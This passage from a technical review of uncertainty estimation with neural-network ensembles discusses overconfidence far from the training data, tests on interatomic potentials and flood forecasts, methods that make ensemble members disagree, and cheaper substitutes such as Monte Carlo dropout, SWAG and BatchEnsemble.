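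Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a general version of this result for ensembles and approximate posteriors. They show that, under mild conditions, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy and the mutual information converge to fixed values as a single input feature goes to infinity. They conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but the fixed value can be high, as it is for the ensemble with one negative slope. Whether detection fails therefore depends on which class each member predicts.

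The earlier model with two weights shows how agreement far from the training data can depend on direction. Its three versions have weights (5, 5), (6, 4) and (3, 7). If their outputs were logits, the inputs (a, 0) would give 5a, 6a and 3a, so all three would become certain of A as a grows. The inputs (2a, −a) would give 5a, 8a and −a, so the first two would become certain of A and the third of B. The single training example, at (1, 1), does not determine the prediction in either direction, but the versions continue to disagree only in the second.

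Regression has no softmax to flatten the differences, so the spread usually keeps growing. For example, the members of an ensemble might be linear models with more weights than training examples, trained on labels without noise from starting weights that are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation α. After training, the standard deviation of their predictions is α times the length of the part of the input that is perpendicular to every training input. Moving the input ten times as far from the origin in the same direction therefore makes the standard deviation ten times as large. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* treats this disagreement as leftover initialization noise because its scale depends on α, as in the model with two weights. But the same formula gives the posterior standard deviation of a Bayesian whose prior for each weight has standard deviation α.

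The error can also grow faster than the spread. Suppose the true value at distance a is a², while three regression members extrapolate along straight lines with slopes 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Between a = 5 and a = 10, the spread doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, but the error of the averaged prediction grows from 15 to 80, or from 18 times the spread to 49 times.

### Confidence under a Gaussian posterior

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights. For two classes, they showed that the confidence of the averaged prediction tends to a limit below 1 as the input moves far from the training data.

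In the simplest case the logit is wa, and the weight w has mean 1 and standard deviation s. A standard approximation gives the averaged probability of A as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

z = a / √(1 + πs²a²/8)

For large a, the 1 under the root is negligible, so the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and z approaches about 1.6/s. If s = 1, the confidence levels off at 0.83.

Each draw of w still gives a nearly certain prediction as a grows. But a Gaussian always includes some negative weights, which predict B, so the averaged probability of A tends to the share of positive weights. For s = 1 that share is 84%, close to the approximation, and the mutual information tends to 0.44 nats. An ensemble with slopes of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 has no negative weights, so it does not capture this uncertainty. Even five exact draws from the Gaussian with s = 1 would all predict the same class 42% of the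 time.

The limit can also be too close to 1 to be useful. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as those three slopes has s = 0.163, and by the same formula its confidence levels off at 0.9999. Kristiadi and colleagues show that when the Gaussian is derived from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, a wider prior lowers the limit but also lowers confidence near the training data. Their theorem covers a Gaussian over all the weights or only those of the last layer. They have no proof for more than two classes, but their experiments suggest similar behaviour.

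### Bounded units and bounded inputs

The ReLU theorem depends on logits that can grow without limit. A tanh unit's output stays between −1 and 1 and levels off as the input moves outward along a ray, so the outputs of a network of tanh units approach constants. A classifier's confidence therefore levels off below 1, and the spread of a regression ensemble stops growing even if the true value keeps changing.

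Layer normalization, which transformers commonly use, rescales each list of hidden values to a standard size, so making the input ten times as large may barely change the output. Batch normalization, by contrast, applies fixed averages after training, which makes it an affine function, so the theorem still holds.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a ray therefore cannot extend forever. In practice, they could still use the same idea to produce inputs that receive high-confidence predictions.

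Experiments on high-dimensional inputs such as images often show the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured how network outputs change as inputs become easier to tell apart from the training data. Across three loss functions and eight datasets, including text and photographs, the outputs moved towards the constant prediction that minimizes the training loss. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training labels. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

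Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the internal features. The later layers' weights respond mainly to the directions occupied by features of training images. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the networks' constant terms dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that these terms give a prediction close to the best one that is the same for every input.

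They studied single networks, but the best constant prediction depends only on the training labels, so it is the same for every member of a deep ensemble. If ten classes are equally common, the members would all drift towards 10% for each class. The ensemble's total uncertainty would correctly be high, but all of it would count as noise in the labels. This may partly explain why Xia and Bouganis found so little disagreement on unfamiliar images with high average entropy.

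### Stretching and compressing carbon

Crystals allow a cleaner test in regression, because researchers can move the atoms step by step and calculate the right answer each time. An interatomic potential uses the positions of atoms to predict their total energy and the forces on them. Chemists train neural networks for this task on results from density functional theory, an accurate but slow quantum-mechanical method.

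*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ensembles of such networks, each with 100 members, trained on about 4,300 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. The first ensemble used different starting weights, and the second used bootstrap samples of the data. The third was a single network with a different random set of units switched off for each member (dropout), and the fourth consisted of copies saved at intervals during one training run.

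On held-out arrangements like those in the training set, the average spread and average error were similar, although the bootstrap ensemble was overconfident about forces. The researchers then calculated each crystal's energy at absolute zero while compressing and stretching its lattice by up to 10%, whereas the deliberately strained graphene in the training set was strained by at most 3%.

The spread rose when the networks began to extrapolate, but more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or even fell while the predictions got worse. This happened with all four ensembles and all three crystals, though for graphite and graphene it appeared only when the range was extended to 20%. For diamond, most of the reference energies were more than one standard deviation from the predicted mean. Under stretching, the predicted energy flattened out where it should have risen.

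The bootstrap ensemble failed even though its members had different training sets, so the missing data variance discussed earlier cannot be the whole explanation. All the bootstrap samples came from the same 4,300 arrangements and had the same gaps.

Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that the spread might fall far from the data because the networks' tanh units saturate at −1 or 1, leaving little room for the members to differ. They checked the last hidden layer of the bootstrap ensemble on graphene. The units had saturated at a strongly compressed lattice spacing of 2.0 ångströms, where the spread was low, and their outputs were more varied at 2.3 ångströms, where the spread was higher. But the units were also saturated near the normal spacing, well inside the training data, so saturation alone doesn't explain the fall in spread. They call the test inconclusive and suggest trying other activation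 functions.

A repeat of the experiment used SchNet, a graph neural network trained on the same data. The SchNet ensemble was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off. Because SchNet's usual activation function has no upper limit, this is further evidence that saturation is not the only cause.

The inputs may also contribute to the ensemble's agreement. Potentials of this kind ignore atoms beyond a cutoff distance. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) describes how one set of atomic features shrinks towards zero as stretching moves an atom's neighbours past the cutoff. A crystal can therefore keep expanding while the numbers that describe it settle near fixed values.

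### Silicon, molecules and other simulations

Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, trained 30 networks on liquid silicon and tested them on eight crystal structures, two kinds of defect and a surface. They chose the liquid because its atoms pass through many different local arrangements, which might prepare the networks for solids. At most crystal volumes, the true energy was outside the ensemble's uncertainty band, with errors of up to about five times the spread. When an atom was missing from the crystal, the error stayed near 1 electronvolt as the surrounding atoms settled, while the spread changed by more than a factor of two.

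The members' errors on held-out liquid samples had an average pairwise correlation of 0.85. One can work out what such a correlation does to the spread. If each member's errors average zero and have the same variance, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, then for a large ensemble

typical error of the mean / typical spread = √(ρ/(1 − ρ))

A correlation of 0.85 gives a ratio of 2.4, and a ratio of five requires a correlation of 0.96. Lu and colleagues also trained ensembles on different samples of the liquid, but the errors were no less alike.

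More recent results on interatomic potentials are mixed. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that disagreement correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error in several comparisons. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested four networks on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.229 between spread and error. They also marked the half of the molecules with the larger spread as unreliable, which was correct for 57.6% of molecules, compared with 60% for calling every prediction reliable. Comparing against the 60% is a little unfair to the ensemble, because marking a random half as unreliable would have been correct for only 50%. The molecules were not chosen to be far from the training data, so the result suggests that shared errors are common even among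 ordinary inputs.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues obtained much better results with only three networks, which they trained on 30,000 structures containing many chemical elements. When they compressed or stretched simple crystals, the spread of the predicted energies rose at least tenfold. On structures from outside the training distribution, the spread of the forces had a rank correlation of 0.846 with the error, higher than for any of the methods they tested that needed less computation. This need not contradict the carbon experiment, in which the spread also rose at first, because a rise in spread can show that extrapolation has begun without showing how far it has gone.

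The spread of river forecasts is also useful for ranking them but misleading in size. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks on weather and river flow data from 269 catchments in western Canada from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022. The table gives the typical error relative to the spread, corrected for the number of ensemble members.

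| Observed flow | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|
| Central 90% of flows | 2.1 |
| Above the 90th percentile of the training years | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Above the highest flow in the training years | 17.9 |

Grouping days by observed flow exaggerates the problem, because it selects days on which the river rose higher than the networks predicted. When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow instead, the ratio was 4.3 in the top tenth. The errors also include noise in the flow measurements, which ensemble spread is not meant to cover. The spread still ranked the errors almost perfectly overall, but ranking days by predicted flow did nearly as well. An engineer would therefore have learned little from the spread except that high water is harder to predict.

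These were LSTMs, networks that process a sequence step by step and whose hidden values stay between −1 and 1. With an ordinary linear output, each member can predict flows only up to a maximum. This limit may be one reason the error outgrew the spread in the largest floods.

Ensemble spread is less misleading when the test data is closer to the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested a five-member ensemble that predicts the air pressure and friction on a car's surface. All the training cars had sloping fastback rears. On estate cars, which have a much blunter rear, the pressure error was 1.35 times as large as on fastbacks, but the spread was only 1.11 times as large. Multiplying every spread by the same factor cannot correct this mismatch. Even so, after the researchers rescaled the spread using separate fastbacks, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 94.7%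 of the values on estate cars, averaged over all outputs.

*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) tests a five-member ensemble on plasmas in two fusion devices and finds a similar partial warning. The error rose steadily with the ensemble's spread, and the intervals widened for the less familiar device, but they were still too narrow for plasmas with the most extreme shapes or pressures.

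Ensemble members can also share an error without a large distribution shift. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam. The networks agreed almost perfectly on five held-out designs, but bands of two standard deviations contained the true displacement only 42.2% of the time on average, against a target of about 95%. The simulations are deterministic, so label noise cannot explain the gap.

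### Harmless and harmful agreement

Agreement on an unfamiliar input does no harm if the members extrapolate correctly. The car ensemble could barely distinguish fastbacks from notchbacks, which have a small step at the rear (AUROC 0.562). But its pressure error was just 4% larger on notchbacks than on fastbacks, so trusting those predictions would have done little harm. Its errors were larger on estate cars, which it detected with an AUROC of 0.883.

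The spread of the silicon networks distinguished accurate predictions from inaccurate ones less well. It was around 2 millielectronvolts per atom for both the face-centred cubic and hexagonal close-packed structures, which differ in how layers of atoms stack. The networks predicted the energies of the cubic structure quite accurately but not those of the hexagonal one, which they wrongly predicted to be the less stable of the two. Lu and colleagues considered rejecting every prediction whose spread exceeded the largest value seen on liquid silicon, also about 2 millielectronvolts. They point out that this would require retraining for all the solids they studied, including those that the ensemble already predicted well.

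The three versions of the model with two weights all predict 20 at (2, 2), and they could be right or wrong. If the true relation is linear, 20 is correct. If the true value grows with the square of the distance, the answer is 40, and all three are wrong by 20. The training example, the members and their spread of zero are the same in both cases.

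## Making members disagree where data are missing

Ordinary training does not require ensemble members to differ where there are no data, so their disagreement there comes from their random starting weights. Several methods try to control this disagreement, either by changing how the members are trained or by adding uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data.

### Random prior functions

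Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add to each member a second network whose random weights never change. Member k then predicts

fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

where pₖ is the fixed network, called the prior function. Training adjusts only fₖ, so that the sum fits the labels. Near the training data, each fₖ learns to compensate for its own pₖ, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing teaches fₖ to do this, so differences between the prior functions remain. Each member also gets its own perturbed training set, with random noise added to the labels or with examples resampled.

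In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives an exact draw from the posterior. Let the labels be y = Xw + ε with noise variance σ², and let the prior for each weight be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance λ. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean A⁻¹Xᵀy/σ² and covariance A⁻¹, where

A = XᵀX/σ² + I/λ

To make one member, draw weights w̃ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every label to get ỹ, and minimize

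|ỹ − Xw|² + (σ²/λ)|w − w̃|²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = A⁻¹(Xᵀỹ/σ² + w̃/λ)

The average of w over the random draws is the posterior mean. The two terms in the bracket are independent, with covariances XᵀX/σ² and I/λ, which add up to A. The covariance of w is therefore A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. If w is written as w̃ plus a trained correction, w̃ becomes the fixed prior function.

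Adding these random draws gives the correct spread in the earlier example, in which someone measured an unknown θ once, with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1. Every member estimated θ as y/2, so the spread was 0 although the posterior variance was 0.5. With the random draws, each member's estimate is (ỹ + θ̃)/2, where ỹ is the label with added noise and θ̃ is a draw from the prior. The variance of these estimates is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Leaving out either the label noise or the draw from the prior would halve this variance.

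No such proof exists for neural networks, and the evidence comes from experiments on exploration. Osband and colleagues tested agents on a task in which only one sequence of N moves earns a reward and each correct move before the reward carries a small penalty. An agent that explores at random needs about 2ᴺ attempts. Among ensembles of 20 networks, only those with prior functions learned the task when N was large, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. Without prior functions, all members can learn from a run of zero rewards to predict zero everywhere. Penalizing each network's distance from its random starting weights, which is equivalent to adding a prior function in the linear case, also failed when N was large.

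These results show that the members disagreed enough to make the agents explore, but not that the disagreement matched the error. The size of the disagreement depends on the scale of the prior functions, which the user chooses.

### Matching a Gaussian process

An ordinary ensemble of infinitely wide networks does not match a Gaussian-process posterior, because each network's initial function has covariance K while training follows the neural tangent kernel Θ. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) correct this by adding to each member a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K. They draw a second set of starting weights, set its last layer to zero, and calculate to first order how much the untrained network's output would change if these weights were added to its own.

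The starting function now has covariance Θ. After training on squared error, an infinitely wide member is an exact draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, whose variance for noiseless labels is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x)

The average prediction stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

Suppose there is one training input and one new input, with K equal to 1 at each and 0.5 between them, and Θ equal to 2 at each and 0.7 between them. The variance at the new input is 0.77 for the ordinary ensemble and 1.76 for the corrected one. Training only the last layer gives 0.75, the posterior variance for kernel K. He et al. prove that last-layer training always gives the smallest of the three variances and the corrected ensemble the largest, though they can be equal. An ordinary wide ensemble therefore overestimates uncertainty if K is the right prior and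 underestimates it if Θ is.

Their experiments show that the larger variance could make predictions slightly worse on data similar to the training data. On flight delays from 2008, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test flights came soon after the training flights, but their performance degraded less as the gap grew. Corrected ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits made about 0.2% more errors on new digits, but were much less confident on pictures of letters. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers showed no clear gain.

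### Pushing members apart during training

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together and make them repel one another. A kernel measures how close two members' weights are:

k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−|wᵢ − wⱼ|²/h)

Each training step moves member i in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The first term pulls the member towards weights with a high posterior probability. The second pushes it away from regions where members are crowded, because the fraction estimates the gradient of the members' log density. The two terms cancel everywhere only when that density equals the posterior, so the ensemble converges to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity.

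A small ensemble can remain far from that limit. In the example with a posterior variance of 0.5, two members with h = 0.5 settle 0.74 apart, so the variance estimate is only 0.27, even when dividing by M − 1. With h = 1 or more, the repulsion near the centre is too weak to keep the two members apart, and they end up at the same value.

Distance between weights is also a poor measure of disagreement, since networks with very different weights can compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried a version that compares predictions instead. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images by either the entropy of the averaged prediction or the members' disagreement.

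| Training images / unfamiliar images | Score | Ordinary ensemble | Repulsion between weights | Repulsion between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing / digits | Entropy | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Clothing / digits | Disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |

Repulsion between predictions made disagreement a slightly better detector in both cases. On CIFAR-10, however, it made entropy a worse detector, though entropy still outperformed disagreement. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.6% to 84.9%.

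One likely reason is that D'Angelo and Fortuin compared the networks' predictions on batches of training images, since nobody can compare them on every possible image. The method therefore pushes members apart on the same images where training on the labels pushes them to agree.

### What forced disagreement costs

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four image datasets. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized disagreement on the training data. They tried four measures of disagreement, including mutual information and a scaled variance of the probability of the correct class.

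Rewarding disagreement worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%, but it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Penalizing disagreement worsened 56% of 82 small-network ensembles, while 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well or better. For three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, the strongest reward for disagreement lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

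Encouraging disagreement can hurt ensembles of large classifiers because their members are usually both confident and right. Suppose four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can disagree only if at least one becomes less confident, and the others have almost no room to compensate. If one drops to 0.5, the average falls to 0.87 and the cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.14. Small networks make more uncertain or mistaken predictions, so disagreement can cancel some of their errors. Regression predictions aren't capped at 1, so a prediction of 9 minutes can offset one of 11 when the true value is 10, and Abe and colleagues found that large regression ensembles could benefit from disagreement.

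An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward produced strong disagreement. Ideally, the reward would create disagreement only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong, but that would require knowing where the errors are.

Using different architectures avoids this direct drawback. When their members performed equally well on average, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. But among more than a thousand ensembles, the best on both familiar and shifted images consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little.

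These experiments measured accuracy, likelihood and calibration, but not the detection of new classes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* suggests that a method can detect new classes better even if it does worse on the other three measures. Abe and colleagues also did not test repulsion between weights or internal features, or rewards for disagreement on images from outside the training set.

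### Choosing where members should differ

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested that last option in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. Their ensemble members were ten output layers on one shared network, trained on a mix of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. They pushed the members' predictions apart on different sets of images, then used mutual information to tell ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images.

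| Images used for repulsion | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.962 |
| Training images | 0.954 |
| Training images cut into patches and shuffled | 0.977 to 0.991 |
| A related set of handwritten characters | 0.995 |

An ordinary ensemble of five networks scored 0.939. Repulsion on the training images was again worse than no repulsion, while repulsion on other images helped. Accuracy stayed at about 83.5%. The three test datasets were not used for repulsion, but two of them also contained handwritten characters. The result shows that disagreement can carry over to similar unfamiliar images, but not that it appears wherever data are missing. A detector based on the density of the network's internal features scored 0.9996 without repulsion.

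### Adding uncertainty with distance

Under a Gaussian posterior over weights, a ReLU classifier's confidence can level off just below 1 as the distance a grows, because the logit's standard deviation grows no faster than its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function made of infinitely many ReLU units, which switch on one after another as the input moves outward. The function's variance grows as a³, so the logit's standard deviation eventually outgrows its mean. The paper proves, using standard approximations, that the probability of each of C classes then tends to 1/C.

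Confidence can approach that limit slowly. In the earlier two-class example with a mean logit of a and a standard deviation of 0.163a, confidence levelled off at 0.9999. Adding a variance of 0.01a³ lowers it to 0.98 at a = 10, 0.83 at a = 100 and 0.62 at a = 1,000.

The added variance is almost zero near the origin, where the training data are assumed to lie, so the network does not need retraining. For the same reason, it has little effect at moderate distances. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images than it does in pixel space. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR@95 only from 29.8% to 29.6% when they set the scale of the variance using familiar images. It fell to 24.2% when they also used artificial noise images, but calibration got somewhat worse. The average for a deep ensemble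 was 51.0%.

Another approach gives the classifier an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compute the ordinary logits as weighted sums of the network's last internal features, but compute the extra logit from the squares of those features, with positive weights. When the features grow with distance from the training data, the extra logit eventually exceeds the others. Rashid et al. prove that, for a ReLU network, the extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction.

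The proof does not determine how far away this happens. If an ordinary class has logit a and the extra class has logit 0.01a² − 5, the ordinary class has a probability of 0.993 at a = 100. The extra class becomes more probable at about a = 105.

Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 outside images to make it useful nearer the data. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that each detector accepted (FPR@95). The far-away inputs are random images multiplied by 10,000.

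| Detector | Far away | Realistic images, CIFAR-10 network | Realistic images, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Density of internal features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Squaring the features solved the problem far from the training data. On realistic images, however, the two kinds of extra class did about equally well, and the improvement came from the outside images.

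Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, offer a guarantee that also applies closer to the data. They train a separate network to estimate the probability q that an input is familiar, and mix the classifier's prediction with a uniform one:

probability of class k = q · pₖ + (1 − q)/K

With ten classes and q = 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, however certain the classifier is. The separate network's last layer has negative weights, so q falls as the network's features grow. Meinke and colleagues can also calculate an upper limit on q across all small changes to a given image. This protects an unfamiliar image with a low q against tampering, but does not ensure that every unfamiliar image has a low q.

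### An assumption about unseen inputs

Each of these methods needs an assumption about regions without data: the scale of a prior function, a kernel, a set of outside images, or a rate at which uncertainty grows. This assumption cannot be checked against the training data. In the model with two weights, the prediction at (1, 0) depends on the difference between the weights, which the training example does not determine. If the prior for that difference has a standard deviation of 1, the reported uncertainty at (1, 0) is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 10, the uncertainty is 5. The models fit the training example perfectly under either prior.

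## Cheaper substitutes for a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble of M members needs M training runs, M sets of weights in memory and M forward passes (computations of an output from an input) for every prediction. Several methods produce M different predictions with less training, less memory or fewer forward passes. The table gives each method's approximate requirements for all three, as multiples of what one ordinary network needs.

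| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights | Forward passes | Where the variation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | Starting weights and data order |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | M | Units switched off at random |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | M | M | Weights saved at different times in one run |
| SWAG | 1 | A few | M | Random draws around the end of one run |
| BatchEnsemble | 1, but slower | Just over 1 | 1, on M copies of the input | Small vectors that rescale shared weights |
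| MIMO | 1, but slower | Just over 1 | 1 | Several subnetworks inside one network |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1 | About 1 | 1 | Narrow networks that run side by side |
| Distillation | M + 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing, or a copy of the ensemble's differences |

The spread from a substitute for a deep ensemble is a useful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if it depends on what the data leave undetermined. One check is whether it shrinks as data accumulate. The average of n bus rides, for example, has a variance of 4/n, which falls from 0.4 for ten rides to 0.0004 for ten thousand. A spread that is the same in both cases cannot be measuring uncertainty that more rides would remove.

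Deep ensembles mostly pass this test. On the sine curve, their spread fell as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the spread of large networks rose at first, when there were very few training images. An ensemble whose members always agree has no spread to shrink, so the spread should also be large when data are scarce.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout randomly switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability at every training step to reduce overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which also keeps dropout on when the trained network makes predictions. The network then gives a different prediction on each pass, and practitioners treat M passes as M ensemble members. Gal and Ghahramani justified this as approximate Bayesian inference, treating the randomly thinned networks as approximate draws from a posterior.

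Osband objected in the same year that this "posterior" need not narrow as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended the argument for a linear network with a single layer. Suppose such a network predicts the duration of the eight o'clock bus as a sum of K weights, each of which it keeps with probability p and otherwise leaves out. The recorded rides average ȳ. Training minimizes the squared error averaged over rides and over random omissions, and this makes all the weights equal to

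w = ȳ / (Kp + 1 − p)

The variance of the prediction between passes is then

Kp(1 − p)w²

Neither formula includes the number of rides or the noise in their durations. With ȳ = 10, K = 10 and p = 0.5, the variance is 8.3 after ten rides and after ten thousand. It does depend on the number of weights and the dropout rate, which have nothing to do with the buses. With 100 weights instead of ten, the variance is 0.98, and with ten weights and a dropout rate of 10%, it is 1.1. The variance is also proportional to ȳ², so a route that takes 20 minutes gets four times the variance of one that takes 10, no matter how many rides have been recorded on each.

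An ordinary ensemble would not give 4/n here either. Every seed leads to the same prediction, so the ensemble's spread is 0, which is wrong for ten rides but nearly right for ten thousand. The dropout variance, by contrast, is wrong by a factor that grows with the number of rides.

The result doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. The training loss includes the variance that dropout causes, so a network with several layers can learn to make its predictions robust to dropout near the training examples while they remain sensitive to it elsewhere. The variance can then differ sensibly across inputs, but with a fixed dropout rate its overall level still isn't guaranteed to fall with more data. A better remedy is to learn the dropout rate together with the weights. In the Bayesian version of the training objective, the prior counts for less relative to the data as the dataset grows, so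 the learned rate can fall.

*Rate-In* (2024) adapts the dropout rate during prediction, because one fixed rate may add too much noise in some layers and too little for some inputs. This makes the spread of predictions more responsive to the input, but does not by itself make the spread depend on the size of the training set.

Nemani and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, found in their own tests that dropout's uncertainty estimates were unstable, changing with the dropout rate, the length of training and the number of parameters. Dropout was also consistently poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It seems safest to read the spread of dropout's predictions as a measure of how sensitive one trained network is to losing some of its units.

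### Several members from one training run

A snapshot ensemble also needs only one training run, but it saves the network's weights several times during that run. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, repeatedly falls and then jumps back up. At each low point, the network settles into a good fit and its weights become a new ensemble member. The jump is meant to move the network to a different solution.

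Researchers disagree about whether snapshots reach different regions of low loss. Gillis and Trappenberg hold that they typically stay in the same region because they come from one run. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, cite studies of training trajectories which suggest that snapshots can reach several regions. The answer probably depends on how high the learning rate jumps and how long the cycles between jumps are. Ashukha and colleagues used long cycles, so their snapshots required much more training than a single ordinary run.

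If total training time is fixed, taking more snapshots leaves less training for each. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles for Industrial Image Classification* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) found that most of its eight snapshots hardly differed from the ensemble's average prediction, while a few early ones differed a lot, even on familiar images. More data should reduce disagreement between well-trained snapshots, much as in a deep ensemble. But some of the spread arises because the early snapshots are undertrained, and how undertrained they are depends on the training schedule.

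SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights periodically near the end of training and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. Each ensemble member is a random draw from that Gaussian. Storing the Gaussian requires the mean, the variances and the main directions in which the weights moved, each of which takes as much memory as a full set of weights.

The width of the Gaussian depends on how much the weights wander, and a one-parameter model shows what controls this. Suppose the prediction for the eight o'clock bus moves a fraction η of the way towards one randomly chosen ride at each step. After many steps, its variance over time is

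ησ² / (2 − η)

With σ² = 4 and η = 0.1, this variance is 0.21 whether there are a hundred rides or a million. It would match the correct variance of 4/n only if η were about 2/n. In this model, SWAG therefore fails the data test for much the same reason as dropout, because a training setting fixes the spread.

An overparameterized network can fit every training label exactly, after which the examples no longer change the weights. The spread of the weights could then vanish even with little data. In practice, random alterations of the training images and penalties on large weights keep the weights moving. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SWAG as well calibrated on familiar data but limited in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each of several independently trained networks closes much of the gap to deep ensembles, but again requires several training runs.

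### Several members in one set of weights

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, proposed, trains all members at once on top of a shared weight matrix W. Member i has two vectors of its own, rᵢ and sᵢ, and its weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The weight in row a and column b is thus the shared weight times the a-th entry of rᵢ and the b-th entry of sᵢ. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of one another. In effect, each member has its own multiplier for every input and every output of the layer.

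For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000,000 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1,000,000 + 4 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 1,008,000, which is 0.8% more than one network. The vectors add a larger percentage of weights in small layers, because the size of a matrix grows with the square of the layer's width, while the size of a vector grows in proportion to the width.

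The method saves memory more reliably than computing time. At prediction time, each member multiplies W by a differently scaled input, so the number of multiplications is about the same as for M networks. A graphics processor can do them in parallel, which takes little extra time if the network is small enough to leave the processor partly idle. In training, the original version saves arithmetic by giving each member only 1/M of every batch. Zamyatin and colleagues, in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, instead trained each of four members on every example. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble of four and 15 for one network.

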